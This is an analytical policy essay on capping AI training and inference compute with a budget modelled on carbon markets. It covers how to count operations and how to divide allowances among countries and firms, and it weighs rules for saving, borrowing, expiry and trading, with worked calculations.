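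If OpenAI's percentage was the same in 2025, final training runs took about 5% of all its compute that year. A budget covering only those runs would have left out the other 95%, and one covering only R&D would have left out half of the total.

The balance between R&D and inference changes from year to year. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, $1.8 billion on inference, which would make R&D almost three-quarters of the total. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI uses a reported figure of $4.1 billion for training, which it takes to mean all R&D compute, and estimates $2.7 billion for inference from the company's revenue and profit margin. On these figures, R&D was about 60% of the total.

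Most of these figures measure spending, while a budget would count FLOP. Denain and Wu warn that a dollar buys less computation in research than in final training, because chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait between runs. Suppose a lab spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on final runs, and a dollar buys half as many FLOP in experiments. Final runs are then 10% of the spending but 18% of the FLOP. The estimates for individual companies are also fragile. Excluding MiniMax's family of video models lowers its percentage from 22.6% to about 12%, and the compute figure for the largest of those models is a rough guess.

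The hypothetical firm's ledger is broadly in line with these estimates. Serving users takes 65 of its 132 units, and the three final runs take 12 of the 67 units it uses for R&D. At this rate, its lifetime budget would last 3.8 years if all its computation counted and 7.5 years if serving were exempt.

Exempting service to users would stop a popular product from using up a firm's research budget, but it would require a boundary between serving and research, which is getting harder to draw. When a firm's own AI agents run experiments, the computation is technically inference, but its purpose is R&D. Conversations with customers can become training data for the next model. Erben and colleagues say that the line between training and deployment is "rapidly dissolving". A budget that counts all computation doesn't need the line, which is a strong argument for a broad budget even if its total has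 to be much larger.

### What counts as one operation?

Chips can do arithmetic in different number formats, such as 16-bit and 32-bit. Halving the number of bits makes each number less precise but typically lets the same chip do twice as many operations per second. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, precision makes only a small difference to a model's performance. They therefore recommend counting all operations equally, as do the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum.

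Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, also works reasonably well for a budget. A firm that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic might train its models twice as fast, but it would also use up its allowances twice as fast. The regulator could instead give less precise operations a lower weight, say 0.9 for an 8-bit operation and 1 for a 16-bit one. It would need evidence for these weights from training runs that differ only in number format, and it would have to update them as engineers got better at using low precision.

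The definition should also cover integer arithmetic, as the Forum's recommendation does. A budget for "floating-point operations", read literally, would let a firm avoid the charge by training with integers.

Extremely simple arithmetic could break the unit altogether. For ordinary language models, developers estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6PD,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An experimental design called BitNet stores parameters in about one bit each and replaces multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, so the same training would count as only 1.6 × 10²³. But they get this number by comparing the energy that the operations use. In a plain count of operations,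 the additions would remain, so the total should fall by no more than about half, to 3 × 10²⁴. The two methods differ by a factor of 19 for the same training run.

Comparing chips is a related difficulty. Epoch AI converts chips into "H100-equivalents", and estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million of them at the end of 2025. (At 40% utilisation, they would use up the hypothetical firm's lifetime budget in about three months.) This works well for estimating an industry's total capacity. But if a new chip is twice as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers and four times as fast with 8-bit numbers, it could count as either two H100s or four. This choice would arise for every new chip if the budget were measured in standard chip-hours, but not if it were measured in operations.

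Small errors matter more for a budget than for a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30%, although the AI Office's draft had allowed only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. For most models, a 30% error won't change which side of 10²⁵ FLOP they fall on. But if the hypothetical firm reported 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over its lifetime and had used 30% more, the unreported 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be more than its chips can perform in a year. Developers can also choose whether to estimate from their hardware or from the formula above. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A firm would pick the lower figure every time, so a budget needs to prescribe one method.

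A lifetime budget also needs counting rules that last. Casper and colleagues recommend revising accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months, to keep up with technology. A threshold can still work under such revisions, and may need them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. But with a lifetime budget, changing the counting rules also changes the size of the budget. If the regulator decided halfway through that 8-bit operations should count half as much, a firm that used mostly 8-bit arithmetic could do nearly twice as much with its remaining allowances. A competitor that had already used up its allowances on the same kind of work would gain nothing unless the regulator also corrected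 the old entries.

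## How could a budget be divided among states and firms?

If governments divided a world compute budget according to present AI capacity, the United States would get about 72% of it, compared with about 4% if they divided it by population. Carbon policy offers several other rules, but none of them can be applied to compute without difficulty. Countries may also find it harder to compromise over compute than over carbon, because compute gives them an advantage over their rivals.

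The example calculations here use a very small world budget of 10²⁸ FLOP. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, these chips would use up the budget in 17 days. A realistic budget might be hundreds of times larger, but most of the rules would still divide it in the same percentages.

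### Past use

Grandfathering gives each user allowances in proportion to its past use. In Bornstein and Bedi's notation,

A = γH,

where *A* is the user's allowance, *H* is its use in a baseline period, and γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. For a lifetime budget, γ is the budget divided by everybody's baseline use. A year's computing at the capacity above comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so a budget of 10²⁸ makes γ about 0.05.

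If allowances are divided in proportion to past use, established users all lose the same proportion, which makes the rule relatively easy for them to accept. The choice of baseline year matters a lot because compute is growing so fast. Suppose one firm used 10²⁶ FLOP in each of the past two years, while another increased its use from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The first firm gets two-thirds of their combined allowance if the baseline is the earlier year, but only one-third if it is the later year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, so they would presumably want a recent baseline.

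But if firms know a baseline period is coming, they can run their chips on pointless jobs to raise *H*. A regulator would do better to choose a period that ended before anyone expected the scheme.

### Population

In 2009, the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) proposed a fixed world budget for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2050. Under the plan in WBGU's *Taking stock before Copenhagen*, everyone would have the same right to emit, so each country would receive a share in proportion to its population. *Set That 110 Limit* (Godoy, 2009) puts the allowance at 110 tonnes per person over four decades. Rich countries would have had to cut their emissions extensively, while countries such as India would have had room to grow, according to Inside Climate News' *German Climate Council Proposes ‘Budget Approach’ to Global Emissions*. A "world climate bank" would have overseen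 trade between them.

The table compares this rule with a division by present AI capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 5% for Europe, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the EU's share slightly lower. The population shares use round figures: 350 million people for the United States, 1.4 billion for China, 450 million for the EU and 8.3 billion for the world.

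| | Share of AI capacity | FLOP by capacity | Share of population | FLOP by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 7.2 × 10²⁷ | 4% | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| China | 10% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 17% | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| EU | 5% | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5% | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Rest of the world | 13% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 73% | 7.3 × 10²⁷ |

Dividing by population cuts the American allowance by a factor of 17. The hypothetical firm with 100,000 chips would use up what remains in about four months. The EU's allowance hardly changes, and the rest of the world gets almost six times as much. Each person's share is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 50 minutes on one AI chip. This is enough for 1,500 chatbot answers at Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per query.

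Many countries wouldn't have enough chips to use their shares. Unless they could rent chips abroad or sell their allowances, much of the budget would go unused, and the effective limit on the world's compute would be far below 10²⁸ FLOP.

WBGU argues for equal shares on the grounds that the atmosphere is a global commons that everyone has a right to use, according to Brot für die Welt, a German Protestant aid agency. AI chips are different, because companies paid for them. A supporter of equal shares could reply that the budget divides the amount of AI risk the world is willing to accept, rather than the chips themselves, and that nobody has a better claim to that than anyone else. I find no decisive answer to this in the carbon debate. *Equality, justice and feasibility*, an ethical analysis of WBGU's approach, objects that equality is a much more complex principle than it first appears.

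*Equality, justice and feasibility* also criticises the official rationale for the size of WBGU's budget, linking that rationale to implausible assumptions about when imposing risks on others is permissible. A compute budget would face the same problem.

"Contraction and convergence" is a compromise between present use and equal shares. The world total shrinks every year, while national shares move gradually from their present levels to equal shares per person. Suppose the world's use of compute falls in a straight line to zero over ten years, and shares converge in a straight line over the same decade. Let *t* run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The American share is then 72 − 68t percent, and the rate of use is proportional to 1 − t. Over the whole budget, the United States gets

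72 − 68/3 ≈ 49%.

The United States gets nearly half of the budget because the world uses most of it early, while the American share is still large. If the world used the budget at a constant rate, the United States would get 38%.

### Disputed figures

Dividing a budget by present capacity requires figures that everyone accepts, but estimates of China's share vary widely. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave China 15% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data and warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that gives China 39% of "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%, though the academy may be counting different hardware.

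Under grandfathering, China would receive 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the academy's figures, more than twice its share by population. China might therefore prefer grandfathering to equal shares per person, if other countries accepted those figures.

Smuggled chips complicate the count further. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Counting these chips in China's baseline would reward smuggling, but leaving them out would understate how much compute the country uses.

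### Output and efficiency

Many carbon markets give factories allowances according to how much they produce. Bornstein and Bedi write this rule as

A = O × B × C,

where *O* is the company's output, *B* is a benchmark for emissions per unit of output, and *C* is an adjustment that is normally 1. Suppose a steelmaker produces a million tonnes and the benchmark is 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. It receives 1.8 million allowances. If it emits only 1.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, it can sell 300,000 of them. Regulators can base the benchmark on the most efficient producers, such as the top 10%.

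In their scheme for AI, *O* is the FLOP a company already performs and *B* is in watts per FLOP. If the company itself uses *E* watts per FLOP, its allowance lets it perform

F = A/E = O × C × B/E.

For a company as efficient as the benchmark (C = 1), the formula reduces to F = O, so a company that doubles its use also doubles its allowance. If its use doubled every year, its allowance in watts would still grow by 80% a year even if the benchmark tightened by 10% a year. In a budget counted in FLOP, efficiency drops out of the formula because every FLOP of output takes one FLOP to produce.

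The regulator could fix a total and give each company a share in proportion to its output. The total would not rise, but each company could get a bigger share by using more compute before the next allocation. Averaging output over several years would weaken this incentive without removing it.

A better measure of output would count something users want, such as answered questions. Companies that used fewer FLOP per answer would then have allowances to spare, as efficient steelmakers do. However, a company could inflate the count with trivial questions, and research has no comparable unit of output.

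### Auctions

An auction doesn't require data on past use, and a new firm can bid on the same terms as an old one. Rich firms would still win most of the allowances, and a leading developer might buy extra ones to keep them from competitors. A limit on each firm's purchases could prevent this. According to Bornstein and Bedi, carbon markets often give allowances away to keep companies from moving to places with laxer rules, and AI companies might also move to such places.

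Governments could use different rules at different levels, for example by dividing the world budget among countries by population and then auctioning each country's share to firms. "Plan A" also combines national caps with auctions, although its permits cover the production of chips and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares these permits to a tax on capital that funds a universal basic income. The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because firms would have to pay before building anything. Everyone would share the revenue, but a small group would still own the chips and robots.

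Christoph suggests using auction revenue to pay for auditors and safety evaluation in countries that lack them. He thinks this would help emerging economies in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which otherwise must either depend on ungoverned foreign AI or attempt an expensive self-sufficiency. At an illustrative price of $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, auctioning 10²⁸ FLOP would raise $10 billion, so even 1% would provide $100 million for audits. Countries could also agree to recognise one another's audits.

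How auction revenue is shared depends on who collects it. If each government auctioned a share of the budget based on its country's present computing capacity, the United States would collect 72% of the revenue, and sharing that money with other countries would require its agreement. Audits would give poorer countries more say over AI but no compute of their own.

### Past training and late entrants

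In climate policy, the principle of historical responsibility means that countries that emitted more in the past should get less of what remains. To apply it to compute, let *s* be a country's fair share, *P* the world's past use, *p* the country's own past use and *B* the new budget. The country's allowance is

A = s(P + B) − p.

Carbon dioxide emissions have accumulated since the nineteenth century, but most AI computation is recent. If capacity has always grown 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of all past use occurred in the last year. The world's total past use would be about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the United States would account for about 1.3 × 10²⁹ of that if its share was always 72%. If *s* is based on population, the United States would receive nothing unless the new budget exceeded about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 13 years of the world's computing at present capacity.

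Counting only the training of leading models would shift even more of the burden onto the United States and China. They account for nearly all the estimated training compute in recent frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

A regulator could count past training compute against a firm's allowance only for models the firm still uses. Suppose two firms each receive 10²⁷ FLOP, and one already has a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶. If that model was trained with today's methods, the other firm must use half its allowance to match it, and deducting 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the owner's allowance would put the two firms level. But if the model is two years old and efficiency has tripled each year, the other firm can match it with 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would be fairer to deduct this smaller amount, the compute needed to replace the model now.

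If existing models did not count against a firm's budget, firms would also have a reason to train as much as possible before the scheme began. To discourage this, the regulator could count the full compute of any model trained after the scheme was announced. It would need good records from that date.

Grandfathering gives nothing to firms that don't exist yet, because they have no past use. In the carbon credit programmes that Bornstein and Bedi describe, every new company that emits less than a baseline earns credits, which means the number of credits can grow without limit. A fixed budget can't allow that, so it needs a reserve for newcomers. The reserve could be small if newcomers only had to match today's models. Suppose one firm enters each year to match a present-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and efficiency triples annually. The first firm needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the second a third as much,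 and so on, for a total that never exceeds 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newcomers would need much more to compete with leading firms that kept improving.

Countries can be late entrants too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, since rescinded, came close to allocating compute among states. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that it gave 18 countries unrestricted access to advanced American chips, effectively barred China and countries under US arms embargoes, and imposed various caps on the rest. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that this would have hurt countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute, such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia, and might have strengthened Chinese alternatives. Grandfathering would put these countries in a similar position.

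### Why agreement may be harder than for carbon

A country that uses less compute for AI may give its rivals a military or commercial lead, whereas a country that emits less carbon dioxide benefits every other country. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as a race and reviews what President Trump is doing to keep America ahead. A government that wants to stay ahead will care about its share of a budget as well as the total.

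By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Equal percentage cuts would preserve this ratio, but equal shares per person would give China four times as much as the United States. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, finds no obvious compromise on the scenario's robot caps, where China has the lead. Equal limits per person would reduce that lead, while the United States would object to caps based on existing numbers. Since each country leads in one area, a deal covering both compute and robots might be easier than a deal on compute alone.

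A more equal division could also make an agreement less stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring a follower with equal compute also requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario about a pause, but the same difficulty would arise under a budget, because a division that looks fairer to the follower would leave the leader less time to respond to cheating.

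Expectations about future shares of compute make a permanent division harder still. A country has a reason to delay an agreement based on present capacity if it expects its share to grow, and to hurry if it expects its share to shrink. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls America's lead in computing fragile, because of political opposition and a shortage of grid capacity at home, and competition abroad. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031. Epoch AI is less optimistic about China's own chips, and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

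But far fewer parties have to agree than in climate negotiations. The United States and China together have over 80% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a lot at stake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with an executive council of just the United States and China, and keeping the number of parties small so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

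A compute budget could compensate countries with small allowances by giving them a share in the benefits of AI that others train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines a similar arrangement in a crisis where the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and agrees to let China verify that American AI development is moving slowly. In return for accepting the American lead, China might get access to the previous generation of models or a direct share of the economic gains.

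## Should allowances be saved, borrowed, traded or made to expire?

A regulator should probably make saved compute allowances lose value every year, because better software lets a FLOP do more the later it is used. There are also good reasons to allow very little borrowing, and to allow trade only if very large training runs need extra allowances. Carbon and air-pollution markets have tried versions of most of these rules. No published compute proposal seems to include expiry, so the expiry rule derived below is an extrapolation and its numbers are illustrative.

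### Saving in emissions markets

Economists call saving unused allowances "banking". *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996) analyses when firms would do it. Suppose an allowance costs €20 today and the interest rate is 5%. A firm that sells it and invests the money at that rate will have €21 in a year, so it should keep the allowance only if it expects next year's price to be above €21. If every firm expects a price of €25, all will keep their allowances. Allowances then become scarcer today and more plentiful next year, which narrows the gap between the two prices to 5%.

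Hasegawa and Salant (2015) explain in their review, *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, that the price rises at the rate of interest if firms can both save allowances and borrow them from future years. If firms want to borrow but can't, the price rises more slowly.

The United States created a market in allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Power companies knew that the second phase would be stricter than the first, which ran from 1995 to 1999. This gave them a reason to save, and they kept about 30% of their first-phase allowances for later.

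Saving and borrowing let firms meet a limit on total emissions at the lowest cost, but not necessarily with the least harm. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms free to move emissions between years will often pollute too much early on and too little later. Firms prefer to delay the cost of cutting pollution because a euro spent in ten years costs less in today's terms than a euro spent now. The timing matters most for pollution that does immediate damage, and much less for carbon dioxide, because warming depends on total emissions.

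Kling and Rubin's remedy, "modified banking", changes the number of allowances in an account over time. With a rate of 5%, a firm that saves one allowance has 1.05 a year later, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.05. Firms then have less reason to pollute early. A compute regulator could use the same tool but would need a negative rate, so that saved allowances shrink.

### Europe's experience with saving

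The EU's carbon market shows what can happen when firms can't save permits. Its first phase ran from 2005 to 2007, and firms couldn't carry permits over into the second. In April 2006, several countries reported that their 2005 emissions had been well below expectations, which meant there might be more permits than firms needed. The price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). Ifri, a French research institute, says the price kept sliding to below €1, and then to less than 20 cents in 2007. Spare permits were nearly worthless by then because they would soon expire and few firms needed more.

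The surplus was one cause of the low prices. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* presents statistical evidence that decisions by France and Poland to ban carrying over permits also contributed.

Firms could save permits from the second phase onwards, and a surplus built up as the economic crisis and other climate policies reduced emissions. By January 2013 it had reached 2.1 billion permits, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2015), an American campaign group. The price was low, around €6 when Hasegawa and Salant were writing, but it didn't fall to almost nothing as it had in 2007, presumably because firms could use their permits in later, stricter years.

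In 2019 the EU began using its Market Stability Reserve to deal with the surplus. If firms hold too many permits, the EU auctions fewer and puts the rest in the reserve. If permits are scarce, it releases some. These adjustments depend on fixed thresholds for the number of permits in circulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million. By the end of 2024 it had cancelled 3.2 billion, according to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026).

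A compute regulator could copy the reserve if it issued allowances every year, but not if it gave out a whole lifetime budget at the start, because it would then have nothing left to hold back. The thresholds would also have to fall over time, because each saved FLOP would achieve more as efficiency improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a stock of 10²⁷ saved FLOP could do nine times as much after two years.

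### Why saving compute is different

Unlike saved carbon permits, saved compute becomes more useful as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year, 10²⁶ FLOP saved for three years will do as much as 2.7 × 10²⁷ would have done at the start. This is a return of 200% a year, far above any normal interest rate.

Even so, some firms might not save their allowances. A firm that wants to train the best possible model once should wait, unless a competitor would overtake it in the meantime. A firm that sells AI services every year also has to consider annual demand. Better software might increase demand so much that the firm needs more FLOP than before, or it might let the firm meet demand with fewer.

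Suppose a group of firms has 10²⁷ FLOP to use over two years, and efficiency triples between the first year and the second. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the firms increase their use of effective compute when its price falls by 1%. If they can move allowances freely between the years and the interest rate is 5%, the ratio of second-year to first-year use is

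3^(ε − 1) / 1.05^ε.

If ε = 2, the firms save allowances and use 73% of the FLOP in the second year. If ε = 1, they use 49% in the second year, about the same as if software didn't improve. If ε = 0.5, they use only 36%, because better software satisfies more of their needs. These figures leave out the cost of chips and electricity. The rebound effect that Wiesner and colleagues expect would mean a high value of ε, but nobody seems to have measured ε for a market with a cap on compute.

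Saving is a problem for a regulator mainly when ε is high or when firms are competing to build one very powerful model. Firms could then use several years' allowances in a short time, using much better methods. Even if few firms saved in most years, the regulator would have to plan for those that did.

### A neutral rate of expiry

The simplest way to discourage saving is to make allowances expire, as in the first phase of the EU's market. But a firm with spare allowances in December then has a reason to use them on anything slightly useful. If the hypothetical firm with 100,000 chips had allowances for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP left near the end of the year, it could use them all in about 58 days.

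Staggered expiry dates would reduce the rush. According to Hasegawa and Salant, RECLAIM, a market for air pollution permits in the Los Angeles area, lets firms save and borrow to a limited extent because its two annual permit cycles overlap. A compute regulator could similarly let half of the year's allowances expire in June and half in December.

Gradual expiry avoids end dates altogether. Suppose a firm saves an allowance for *A* FLOP for *n* years, while efficiency grows *g*-fold each year. Let *s* be the fraction of the allowance that survives. Without saving, the firm gets effective compute of *A*. With saving, it gets A × s × gⁿ. The firm gains nothing by waiting if these are equal, so

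s = 1/gⁿ.

At g = 3, an allowance loses two-thirds of its value each year, or about 9% a month. After three years, an allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If efficiency really grows *h*-fold a year, an allowance saved for *n* years has (*h*/*g*)ⁿ times its original effective compute. The table shows this multiple when the regulator assumes that efficiency triples each year (*g* = 3).

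| Years saved | FLOP left from 10²⁶ | Effective compute if h = 2 | If h = 3 | If h = 6 | If h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.67 of the original | 1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.44 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.30 | 1 | 8 | 37 |

A firm that waits three years still gains eightfold if the true rate is 6, but loses 70% if it is 2. In the second case the rule pushes firms to train sooner, which could be dangerous if safety research needs time. Firms would also have a reason to do their experiments early, and the results could make everyone's software improve faster than the regulator assumed.

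Applying this rule to a lifetime budget issued all at once would make the budget run out much sooner. Without expiry, the hypothetical firm's 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP last about four years. If the unused part shrinks continuously at a rate of two-thirds a year, the budget lasts about a year and a half, during which the firm uses 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the other 3.1 × 10²⁷ expire.

To keep operating at its current rate for ten years under this rule, the firm would need a starting budget of about 6.8 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 13,000 times as large. A budget that size would hardly limit a firm that could get more chips quickly. Expiry therefore suits yearly allowances better than a single lifetime grant.

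But expiry removes only the advantage of waiting to use allowances. If the regulator issues the same number every year, the effective compute they allow still triples annually. To keep effective compute level, the regulator would also have to cut the number issued each year to a third of the previous year's.

Chip failures don't affect *g*. If a tenth of the firm's chips fail each year and it doesn't replace them, its 100,000 chips become about 73,000 after three years. The firm can't then use its allowances as quickly, but an allowance for 10²⁶ FLOP still covers 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator therefore can't estimate *g* from the rate at which the chips depreciate in the firm's accounts. Cheaper chips don't affect *g* either, but they make computation more affordable, which may give firms another reason to save allowances.

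### Who would set the rate?

Published estimates of *g* range from less than 2 to 60, so somebody would have to choose a figure from poor evidence. An independent agency could pick a set of tests each year and ask developers for the least training compute they had used to reach each score. Public information wouldn't be enough, because companies keep many of their methods secret. The agency could also train small models with the newest methods, but this would understate some improvements, which save much more compute in large runs.

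Developers would have reasons to distort the figures. A firm with many saved allowances would want a low estimate of *g* and might hide its best methods. A competitor with none would want a high estimate, so that the first firm's savings shrank faster. The agency would need access to training records and would have to treat both firms' claims with suspicion.

Economists have faced a similar problem with pollution permits. *A Tradable Permit System in an Intertemporal Economy* points out that to set the right rate of return on saved permits, a regulator normally needs to know the path of efficient permit prices in advance. The rate is easier to set in special cases, such as when the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution is constant, which makes the right rate equal to the ordinary interest rate. According to Hasegawa and Salant, Leiby and Rubin admit that their version of modified banking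 requires so much information that a regulator might prefer to issue the right number of permits each period and ban saving and borrowing.

If the agency found its estimate of g was wrong, it could correct the balances. Suppose it had assumed g = 3 and discovered after three years that the true figure was 6. An allowance for 10²⁶ FLOP, already reduced to 3.7 × 10²⁴, would have to shrink by another factor of eight, to 4.6 × 10²³. Firms would object to losing allowances they had saved under the old rule. The agency could avoid this by changing only the future rate, but savers would then keep what they had gained from the error.

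The EU's recent dispute over its reserve suggests how political such a decision could become. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits altogether. The member states wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then set the limit at 800 million permits. They and the European Parliament settled on 700 million in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reported that Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, but that the member states still had to adopt it formally.

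Mondaq's *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve* describes how a mechanism for removing surplus permits came to serve industrial competitiveness and energy security as well. An expiry rate for compute allowances would attract at least as much lobbying, because a small change in the rate could be worth billions of dollars to a leading developer.

A simpler rule would discourage a firm from using too much of its savings in any one year. An American market for nitrogen oxides let firms save allowances but made them give up extra ones if they used savings above a threshold. For compute, a regulator might count saved allowances at full value up to 10% of a firm's current annual allocation, and at half value beyond that. This requires no estimate of *g* and makes a sudden jump harder, though patient firms would still gain from waiting.

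### Borrowing

The UK sets national carbon budgets that each cover five years. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government may borrow only up to 1% of the next budget to add to the current one, and it must first take advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent body. The five-year period already gives the country some flexibility, since lower emissions in a mild winter can offset higher emissions in a cold one.

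Other schemes have allowed more borrowing. Hasegawa and Salant report that the EU's market let firms use permits from the next year's issue without limit. The Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the US House of Representatives but never became law, would have let firms borrow freely from the next year, and with interest from the four years after that.

Even if borrowing is banned, firms that surrender allowances only once a year can exceed their holdings in March and obtain the missing allowances by the end of the year. According to Hasegawa and Salant, every scheme has worked this way, with settlement periods of up to three years. California has a three-year period but requires firms to surrender 30% of the allowances they need each year. For compute, a safer rule would require the allowances for a large training run before it begins.

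A firm gets less capability from an allowance by borrowing it than by waiting to use it. If a firm borrows 10²⁶ FLOP from its allowance four years ahead and efficiency triples every year, it gives up a future run with 81 times as much effective compute. A regulator who cares only about the most powerful model a firm could ever train might therefore welcome borrowing.

A regulator who wants time to prepare for new capabilities would worry about borrowing. A firm that borrows gets its model sooner, and repayment can't undo the training or the discoveries that came with it. Repayment would also mean leaving chips idle in the future, when each FLOP is worth more. The firm might go bankrupt before it repays, or become so important that the government forgives the debt. A borrower near the end of a lifetime budget would have little left to repay with.

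The neutral expiry rule shouldn't apply in reverse to borrowing. It would let a firm use 10²⁶ FLOP today and return only 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. By repeating this, the firm could turn a small future allowance into a very large amount of computation now, and the total in FLOP would no longer be fixed. A firm that borrows should return at least one FLOP for each FLOP it used, even if allowances it saved would have shrunk over the same period.

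A borrowing limit like the UK's, 1% of the next budget, would leave room for mistakes but not for an additional large run. If the hypothetical firm's next budget equalled five years of computation at its present rate, it could borrow about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or what all its chips could do in 18 days. The regulator could also ask borrowers for a cash deposit, which they would recover on returning the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi describe a similar deposit that AI companies would pay before training and partly recover if the model turned out to be efficient.

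Releasing a lifetime budget in instalments would also prevent early use. If the firm received its 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in ten equal instalments, its chips would use up each one in just under five months. If it could not borrow, the firm would have to slow down or wait for the next instalment. It could still save several instalments, so the regulator would need a rule on saving too.

### Trading and very large runs

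Trade lowers the cost of meeting a cap, and Christoph expects a market to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses. Trade also helps because a regulator setting fixed shares can't know in advance which firms will have the best ideas.

But the most valuable use may be a very large training run. Suppose 20 firms each have an allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP, and one buys all the others' allowances. It can then train a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, where a tenfold increase in effective compute adds one point, the best possible model rises from 26.0 to 27.3, even though the industry's total compute hasn't changed.

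Trading permits for local air pollution can cause a similar problem. If factories around one town buy permits from factories far away, total pollution stays within the cap but the town's air gets worse. Tietenberg, an economist who studied the first two decades of permit trading, notes that location is often prominent in debates about acid rain.

RECLAIM deals with this by dividing its area into zones and barring firms on the coast from using permits from inland. Zones suit air pollution because weather patterns are fairly stable. Compute could become concentrated in any firm in any country, so a compute rule would have to depend on the buyer or the training run.

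Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983) compared several kinds of permit system in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* and proposed "pollution offsets" as the most promising. In an offset system, firms may trade as long as the air at every monitoring point stays within the legal standard. If a tonne from the buyer adds twice as much pollution at a critical monitoring point as a tonne from the seller, the buyer needs two of the seller's permits for each tonne it emits. An equivalent rule for compute would make a buyer give up more allowances per FLOP if its computation is riskier than the seller's.

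The table compares some possible rules for the 20 firms. In each case, one firm buys as many allowances as it can use.

| Rule | Largest possible run | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10²⁶ FLOP | 26.0 |
| Free trade | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 27.3 |
| No firm may hold more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 26.5 |
| Two bought allowances cover one FLOP | 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 27.0 |
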